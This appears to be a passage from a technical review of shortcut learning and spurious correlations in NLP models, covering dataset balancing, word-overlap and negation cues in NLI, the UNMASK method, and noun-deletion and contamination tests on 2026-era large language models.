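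To detect these imbalances, Gardner and colleagues calculate a test statistic for each word and label:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is one third for NLI. Suppose 48% of the hypotheses containing "never" are contradictions. With 50 of them, the denominator is 0.067 and *z* is about 2.2. With 1,000, the denominator falls to 0.015 and *z* rises to about 9.8.

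A *z* of 2.2 is weak evidence when many words are tested. About 1.4% of uninformative words would score that high by chance, which is nearly 400 of the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the required *z* to about 5. If 48% of the examples containing "never" are contradictions, the word would need roughly 250 occurrences to reach that threshold.

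A very common word can pass the test with a tiny imbalance. If a word occurs 100,000 times, it is enough for 34.1% of those occurrences to have one label instead of 33.3%. The words with the highest *z* for neutral in SNLI are "for" and "to", and "there" has the highest for entailment. Earlier studies missed these words because they ranked words by the strength of the association. A high *z* means that a correlation is almost certainly real, but it may be too weak to help a model much.

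Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models had learned these correlations. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, gave each label a higher average probability for its high-*z* words than for its low-*z* words. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2.2 points. The SNLI model had therefore learned the correlations, but a single word is a very unusual input, and the model may rely less on that word when it compares two full sentences.

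Editing the examples can remove such correlations if the edits change the correct label about half the time. Suppose a word occurs in 60 positive and 40 negative texts. If edits elsewhere in the text reverse half of the labels in each group, the edited texts are split 50 to 50. If they reverse every label, the split is 40 to 60, and the word predicts the opposite label. The contrast sets described earlier show both cases. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the answer about 43% of the time for the median word, and the edited questions had almost no detectable correlations. In the film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals.

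### What would be lost by balancing every word

In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, a word such as "pizza" can be informative about the label even though the label is invariant to it, meaning that replacing the word never changes the correct answer. This complicates the case for balancing the data until no single-word correlations remain, which is the obvious remedy if all of them are spurious.

Eisenstein also explains why some correlations matter more than others. The link between "pizza" and praise depends on how often people praise pizza and could reverse in a city that prefers sushi, while the link between "delicious" and praise depends on the word's meaning, which rarely changes. A model that learns the "pizza" link is more likely to fail on new text. The most dangerous correlations are therefore those where a word helps predict the label but changing the word would not change the label.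 Balancing every word across labels would also be nearly impossible. Even in a grammar that produces only short sentences about two foods, several frequencies must match exactly, and a larger grammar adds more such conditions.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when every word occurs equally often with each label. Their example has four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label. A model can get a perfect training score by memorising the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

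Balancing the pairs as well would remove that shortcut, but longer phrases could then become shortcuts. If balancing continues up to the length of the longest text, every text must appear equally often with each label, and a model can learn nothing from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and still leave enough useful information.

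They also argue that many of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A model trained on data in which gifts please people exactly half the time would lack that default. The objection is strong for training data but weaker for test data, where removing the default shows whether a model notices the sentence that overrides it. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data mainly for evaluation and are less sure it is needed for training.

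As further evidence, Schwartz and Stanovsky cite datasets that several groups built by discarding the examples that a model found easy. Larger models soon did well on these datasets anyway. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scores rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky believe that the larger models had found subtler correlations, but the scores alone don't show whether the models did this or improved in understanding.

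### Cues that a good model also needs

Balancing works for some cues but not others. Joshi and colleagues' distinction between irrelevant features (such as a director's name) and necessary ones (such as negation or word overlap) helps explain why.

Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant feature they added to MNLI, two exclamation marks at the end of some hypotheses. For each feature, they split the training pairs into two groups and balanced the labels within each group. They then trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. With the exclamation marks, the choice of training group made little difference. With overlap, a model trained only on pairs that shared most of their words did badly on pairs that shared few, especially when the answer was entailment. Overlap didn't correlate with the label in its training data, so a shortcut learned from such a correlation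 can't explain the failure. The two groups probably require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" requires vocabulary, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires geography.

They also tried deleting each feature from RoBERTa's internal representations by repeatedly removing the directions from which a linear probe could detect it. Removing the exclamation-mark feature did little harm, but removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the pairs that contradict the overlap rule, presumably because the model must identify which words match before it can determine how they are related.

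Necessary features are also harder to test. A tester can change a director's name and check that the answer stays the same. Removing "not" should change the answer, so the test has to keep "not" and alter something else, and the model may fail because of that other change. Joshi and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the choice of test. Their table gives accuracy on sentence pairs that share most or all of their words but in which the first sentence does not entail the second.

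| Model | HANS | MNLI pairs with over 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

BERT hardly seems to use the overlap shortcut on MNLI's own pairs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that HANS exaggerates the problem by including constructions that are rare in MNLI. But the MNLI figures may understate the problem, because a model can get some of these pairs right using a separate rule about negation.

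### Why a model prefers one feature to another

BERT's failure on HANS is puzzling because probes can recover who did what to whom from its representations more than 90% of the time, and the counterexamples in MNLI provided some evidence against the overlap rule.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that two quantities determine which feature a model uses. One is how easily the model can extract each feature from its representations after pretraining. The other is how many training examples contain the spurious feature without the target feature, their term for the feature that determines the label.

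One measure of extractability is minimum description length, the number of bits needed to tell someone who has the model's representations which examples have the feature. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately takes few bits. Two features can therefore differ greatly in extractability even if a classifier can eventually detect both with the same accuracy.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2, which took about 400 bits to describe. The target feature varied:

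- When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, it took about 300 bits. The network stopped relying on the 2 once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples were counterexamples.
- When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, it took almost 400,000 bits. The network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

Next, they fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets that each paired a grammar rule with a spurious feature. In one, the rule was that "ever" must fall within the scope of a negation or something similar, and the spurious feature was the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" follows the rule and contains a negation word. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains one but breaks the rule.

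The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the better the model did. Lovering and colleagues report rank correlations for four pretrained models: 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, where 1 is a perfect match between the two rankings. For a network without this kind of pretraining, the correlation was only 0.14, and on most datasets that network needed half of the examples to be counterexamples. For some pairs of features, the pretrained models chose the target without any counterexamples.

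If the same holds for NLI, BERT relied on word overlap because it is easier to extract than sentence structure. But Lovering and colleagues used sentences generated from templates, and their study is correlational. They did not test whether making a feature easier to extract causes the model to use it more.

Pretraining may also affect a model's preferences more than its knowledge. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words. Even the models with little pretraining could represent grammatical features, but they tended to choose a superficial rule when the training data allowed either a superficial or a grammatical one. More pretraining mainly taught the models to favor grammatical features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that the preference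 for easily extracted features also appears when models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

### How much a few counterexamples matter

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 counterexamples in the MNLI training data, which are pairs that are not entailed although every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because they matched words differently.) To test whether pairs like these explain why pretrained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap.

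Removing 6.4% of the training data left most of the pretrained models no better than chance on HANS, while removing the same number of pairs at random did not. So pretraining had made the models better at learning from a small minority of examples that broke the overlap rule, rather than generally resistant to the rule. That minority is larger than the figure of 727 suggests, since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs. In nearly all of these, the two sentences shared many but not all of their words.

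These examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes and got 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Stopping training when the MNLI score levels off therefore produces a model that relies on the shortcut more than it has to.

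The number of counterexamples needed depends on how hard they are to learn. Quora's question pairs include 247 that, like the pairs in PAWS, use the same words but differ in meaning.

| Model | HANS, after training on MNLI | PAWS, after training on Quora |
|---|---|---|
| BERT design, no pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa | 74.1% | 42.6% |
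| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Larger models and more pretraining helped on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as HANS sentences and have more complex structures. The slower learning on PAWS fits Lovering and colleagues' account that models need more evidence to use a feature that is harder to extract.

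### Testing which correlations a model uses

These findings help to predict which correlations a model will pick up, but someone with a particular model has to test it. The UNMASK method of Ravuru and Srivastava automates both the search for correlations and the test. For MNLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a sample of 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes patterns that might be spurious. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
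2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. A statistical test looks for an association between each pattern and each label in 70% of the data, then repeats the test on the other 30%. Patterns that pass both times receive a score for their strength, frequency and precision, and the ten best go forward.
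4. The trained model classifies pairs that have the pattern but not the associated label. The pattern stays in if the model gives the associated label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern with as little change as possible. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the relation between the two sentences is the same.
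6. The model classifies the original and edited pairs. The pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

Steps 5 and 6 check whether the model uses the correlation found in the data. A model might do badly on the pairs in step 4 for reasons unrelated to the pattern, such as their difficulty, but an edited pair differs from its original mainly in the pattern.

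The next table shows the results for BERT and RoBERTa. "Frequency" is the share of pairs with the associated label that contain the pattern. The change in probability seems to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's was below three points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Frequency | Change in probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | both |
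| Over half of the shorter sentence shared | entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | both |
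| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

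BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The paper's introduction wrongly gives 2.86 as the odds ratio for "never". In the results, that figure is for a group of 21 negation words.

The result in the last row is safer to treat as inconclusive, although Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a striking case of a strong correlation that neither model used. The pattern is so rare that only 27 edited pairs were available, and by their own calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop of 7.4 points was also larger than the drops for two of the patterns that BERT was counted as using.

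The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported, because both models classified the same edited pairs. It also suggests that the edits did not change the correct answers, at least for the three patterns that only BERT used. If they had, RoBERTa's confidence should have fallen too.

Edit quality matters more for the other contradiction patterns. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs clearly kept the correct label and that the other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect model's average probability for contradiction would fall by about ten points, more than the 7.9-point drop for negation words. The five borderline edits were too subtle to have that large an effect, but they could account for part of the drop. The overlap patterns have the same weakness as all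 synonym swaps, because a model that is merely unsure of the new words will also lose confidence.

None of the sentiment patterns tested counted as one that BERT used. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, most of them lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent". Removing a pattern changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. The edits had to keep the sentiment, so another positive expression had to replace "superb", and BERT evidently recognised it. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words. Although it comes from one training run of one model, it does show that careful rewording doesn't always lower a model's confidence, which makes the larger drops on MNLI more convincing.

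On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa both used all ten patterns that UNMASK found. Edits that removed the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered the predicted probability that a comment was toxic by 52 points for BERT and 51 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's advantage on MNLI did not carry over to this dataset.

The method's main limitation is that it removes all the patterns in a comment together. If a comment names a group and also contains an insult, the measured drop includes the effect of removing both. Each drop is therefore an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still counted as using nine of the ten toxicity patterns.

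The MNLI results come from joint removal, and the patterns overlap heavily. Three of the ten measure shared words, six involve negation or words such as "always", and one concerns length. BERT's nine patterns may therefore be only three cues. The search also misses any shortcut that a line of code can't express, such as a writing style or a topic, so a model that passed every test could still rely on one.

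## Do large language models still use lexical and syntactic cues?

Large language models are usually tested on a dataset without being trained on its examples, so early studies looked for cues they could have learned from ordinary text. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that GPT-3.5 and two other models were about twice as likely to report that an unsupportive premise entailed a hypothesis when they already classified the hypothesis as true. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, added irrelevant truths such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%.

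Some of the cues that misled BERT did not mislead GPT-4. It got 100% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from HANS right, compared with BERT's 16%, but only 73.5% of the subsequence pairs. Negation may not explain all of GPT-4's drop on the lengthened hypotheses, because inserting repetitions of phrases such as "red is red" also lowered its accuracy, to 67.4%.

### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted whole classes of words from NLI pairs and measured how well eight large language models could still label them. They ran four open models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and used the other four through a cloud service (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7).

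Their measure, retention, is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives the deletion. If *s* is the accuracy on intact pairs, *s′* the accuracy after the deletion and *c* the accuracy expected from guessing, then

*R* = 100 · (*s′* − *c*) / (*s* − *c*)

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 88.9% on intact MNLI pairs, 55.6 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Without nouns, its *R* was 63, meaning it kept 63% of that margin, or about 35 points, so its accuracy was still about 68%.

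Damaged sentences also lead many models to favour one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of the intact ones. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, then picked the label with the highest result. The correction raised DeepSeek's retention from 22% to 49%. Label scores aren't available for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their figures are uncorrected.

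| Model | MNLI accuracy, intact | MNLI, kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy, intact | ANLI, kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
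| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept a clearly larger share on MNLI than on ANLI. The larger OLMo 3 was hardly more robust than the smaller one.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap to cues that MNLI contains and ANLI mostly lacks. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Many ANLI passages come from Wikipedia and concern particular people, places and dates, so deleting nouns may remove more of the information that matters. Deleting only the numbers left the four open models with 96% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI, a difference that cues in MNLI cannot easily explain. The gap was also much smaller when verbs were deleted, with GPT-4o keeping 71% on MNLI and 64% on ANLI.

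ANLI's hypotheses also contain clues to the label. Without the premise, GPT-4o kept 37% on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI. A model that knows whether a statement about a real person is true can often guess the label, much as McKenna and colleagues found.

A model can look robust because of facts it has learned, even when the wording contains no cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. A simple classifier couldn't predict the answers from the wording of the questions. Yet without the passages, the five models with reported scores kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance ability to rank "yes" questions above "no" questions, most likely because they had already learned many of the answers.

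### Had the models seen the test before?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a model might recognise a damaged pair from its pretraining text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in several ways.

They hid one word in each item, choosing only words that did not appear elsewhere in the item, and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. It recovered 29% of the hidden words in MNLI and between 27% and 34% in the three rounds of ANLI, so it showed no special familiarity with MNLI. They also measured the probabilities OLMo 3 32B assigned to the least likely words of each item, since unusually high probabilities can mean that a model has seen a text. These probabilities were highest for the first two rounds of ANLI, not for MNLI.

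For OLMo, they searched the public pretraining data of the previous version, OLMo 2. They found 13-word strings from 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but from only 21% of MNLI's premises. Long hypotheses from either dataset hardly ever appeared. The data therefore contained much of the Wikipedia text behind ANLI but few of the test items. Robustness was lower on ANLI, the benchmark with more of its text in the data.

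Finally, they compared pairs whose premise their search had found with pairs whose premise it had not, across four open models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Seven of these 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when about four would by chance, and the differences went in both directions. But the search could detect only exact copies, and nobody outside the companies knows what GPT-4o or Grok 4.7 was trained on.

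The evidence that large language models use these cues on MNLI itself is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to split the pairs into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones, and the smaller OLMo and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. GPT-4o instead lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs.

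### New sentence pairs

To rule out memorisation more directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia articles or news summaries written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses. For 168 pairs, they were given MNLI's instructions and examples, and for 148 they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs matched old and new versions of the same Wikipedia sentence. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and a pair stayed in only if they agreed with its intended label and nobody flagged a problem.

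The next table gives accuracy on intact cue-free pairs, then retention after two kinds of deletion. The first removes the nouns, and the second removes everything except nouns and verbs, including function words such as "the", "not" and "never".

| Model | Cue-free accuracy, intact | MNLI-style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MNLI-style, nouns and verbs only | Cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
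| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 93.9% | 50% | 42% | | |

When nouns were removed, every model tested kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. Removing function words reversed this difference. None of the models can have seen these items, so memorisation can't explain the pattern.

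This doesn't show that the models were taking a shortcut. Suppose the premise is "The doctor thanked the lawyer after the trial" and the hypothesis is "The doctor never thanked the lawyer". Without nouns, the hypothesis becomes "The never thanked the", which still contains the negation. With only nouns and verbs, it becomes "doctor thanked lawyer", which the premise entails. A contradiction written without negation, such as "The doctor snubbed the lawyer", is still a contradiction without its function words. An ideal reader forced to guess would also do worse on the MNLI-style pairs without the function words, because those words carried the meaning. This fits Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's conclusion that we learn as much about the benchmark as about the model from such deletions.

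All eight models got 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free pairs right, so they could draw the inference without the usual cues when given the complete sentences. These were easy inferences, since the selection removed any pair on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. OLMo 3 7B scored 94.6% on these pairs and 51.4% on ANLI.

The samples are small. With 148 pairs, a score of 93% has a margin of error of about four points, and the margin for retention is more than ten points, so DeepSeek's 53% and 49% are practically the same. The agreement of all eight models is stronger evidence than any one model's scores, but the models labelled the same pairs, so a quirk in how the pairs were written would have affected all of them. Most pairs got a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The MNLI-style pairs also contain stronger cues than MNLI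 does. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on them, compared with 54.3% on MNLI and 41.9% on the cue-free pairs.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, departed from the pattern on the older benchmarks. It did better on ANLI than on MNLI and, without nouns, kept nearly the same share on both. Reasoning may have helped it use the remaining information. But this is one model tested on 400 items per task, and part of the difference may come from the lack of correction for favourite answers, which more than doubled DeepSeek's retention on MNLI. The paper says every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3, also uncorrected, kept 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. On the new pairs, Grok followed the others, keeping 50% on the MNLI-style ones and 42% on the cue-free ones.

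### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A model could also learn a grammatical cue if questions about one subject tend to have the same form. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate a subject area with a syntactic template, which is a frequent sequence of parts of speech. They used five versions of each prompt and illustrate these with a question about Paris.

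The scores in the table are for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after fine-tuning on prompts that tied each kind of fact to one template. "In-domain" test prompts used the template the model had learned for that kind of fact, and "cross-domain" prompts used the template for another kind.

| Version | Example | Same template | Same meaning | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
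| Exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as a city's country or a film's director. They kept the wording vague so that it wouldn't give away the subject. For countries, the exact version was "{place} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {country}". For a cross-domain test, they put the same place and country into the sentence used for another subject, such as genres.

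Accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40 across domains. It fell by 0.51 for the one-billion-parameter model and by 0.41 for the seven-billion-parameter model, so increasing model size didn't eliminate the problem. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a spurious link between syntax and domain that could override meaning.

The large drop shows that the template influenced the answer, but the wording was so vague that the model had little else to use. A sentence that merely associates the United Kingdom with something could end in "London", "England" or "Europe", and during training the template was the best indication of which answer was expected. When a new template led one of the models to answer "England" instead of "London", the researchers counted this as an error, although nothing in the sentence ruled out "England".

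The antonym result is also weaker evidence than it seems. The phrase meant to express the opposite of having "a fundamental association" was "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment from something is close to being attached to it, so it was somewhat reasonable for the model to give the same answer.

The nonsense prompts are the best test of whether grammar alone was responsible, because they kept the parts of speech and little else. Accuracy on them was 0.13. The paper opens with a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were rare in the controlled experiment. Accuracy was still 0.84 on paraphrases, which changed the template. The model therefore depended more on familiar, fluent wording than on the sequence of parts of speech.

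In a second experiment, Shaib and colleagues tested models in general use with prompts from FlanV2, a public collection that fits each task's examples into a fixed set of templates. The researchers had not controlled what these models learned, so they used the models' answers to classify the templates. A template counted as in-domain for an example if the model answered that example correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. The researchers then changed the wording.

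With synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets was 0.69 in-domain and 0.36 cross-domain, and its accuracy on an NLI task was 0.44 and 0.21. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no gap, scoring 0.33 in both conditions on the tweets and 0.84 and 0.81 on the NLI task. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the NLI examples.

They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. The sorting is also a problem, because a wording is likely to succeed or fail as similar wordings did, whether or not the model links syntax to subjects. The groups also seem to have been tiny, since Llama 4's scores on the tweets match whole numbers out of six in-domain and out of nine cross-domain.

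Shaib and colleagues also report that this kind of dependence weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests. They did not test reasoning models.

### Can use a cue, or needs it?

A model that can use cues in the hypothesis when the premise is missing may not need them when it has both. Edits that change the correct label but keep the cue can show whether the model still relies on it.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) started with pairs that a hypothesis-only model labels correctly, then edited the premises to change the correct label while leaving every cue in the hypothesis intact. A RoBERTa model trained on the full pairs was able to follow the new premise and override the cue, although its training data was full of such cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*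 (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and to prompted models, and found that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

McKenna and colleagues had run a similar test on large language models. They started from pairs in which the entailment holds in only one direction and replaced the premise's verb phrase at random, which removed nearly all the entailments but left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" if they had separately labeled the hypothesis true.

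They also split the original pairs by whether the apparent truth of the hypothesis pointed to the right label. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when it did and 10.8 when it didn't, so GPT-3.5 needed the cue on these pairs. The same kind of cue made little difference to PaLM on an older and more varied NLI test, where the corresponding scores were 87.1 and 83.4.

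An inference from "India exports tons of rice" to "India exports rice" remains valid if the country and the food change. But replacing names with other common ones of the same kind also reduced the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised, from 92.3% to 55.3%. Its precision rose slightly, so part of the drop came from a general tendency to predict entailment less often when statements were unfamiliar.

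A second cue in that study was word frequency. Rare words tend to be more specific than common ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore often guess the direction of an entailment by checking which verb is rarer. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to report a false entailment when the premise had the rarer wording, in a test that replaced names with placeholders and again used unrelated premises. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that fine-tuning on NLI data increases models' reliance on frequency, and that models do worse on pairs where this cue suggests the wrong answer. Most of the models in that paper had about eight billion parameters, and the largest was LLaMA-3-70B.

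Success on partial input is harder to interpret for models that reason before answering. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options of multiple-choice questions but not the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions. Asking the models to reason first significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 comparisons when they saw the full question, and in 15 of 36 when they saw only the options.

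The models' written reasoning suggests how they answered without seeing the question. Sometimes a model used a shallow trick, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred what the missing question must have been. When models tried to reconstruct ARC questions, the reconstruction had the right meaning in 83% of cases where the answer was correct and 9% where it was wrong. Calling this a shortcut would be misleading, because reconstructing a question from its answer choices takes skill.

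There are two reasons for caution. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, though Balepur and colleagues found that the reasoning usually matched the choice and mentioned cues they had planted. The models may also have seen some of the questions before, even though no reconstruction exactly matched the original question.

### Both routes inside one model

Some experiments on model internals suggest that a shortcut and the correct computation can operate at the same time. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examined open models that complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The models typically preferred "bird" less strongly than they did after "can fly", so the negation had some effect. Disabling certain attention modules, the parts of the network that pass information between words, largely restored the right preference.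 The models had evidently processed the negation, but a stronger association between flying and birds outweighed it. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a wrong answer alone, because removing the suspected cause removed much of the error.

Word overlap also influences models' internal representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor was often closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was. This happened at every layer, though less often in later ones. Models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed a colour or swapped who did what to whom.

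These distances don't show that the models would answer wrongly. Rizwan and colleagues reduced each sentence to one vector, either the average of its word vectors or the last one, but a model answering a question can use all the word vectors. The results matter more directly for search engines and other systems that compare sentences by single vectors.

### Everyday questions and the models of 2026

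Most tests of the strongest models use a different kind of cue, a prominent detail rather than a word that happens to correlate with a label. In February 2026, a question spread on social media that asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking because the distance was short, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

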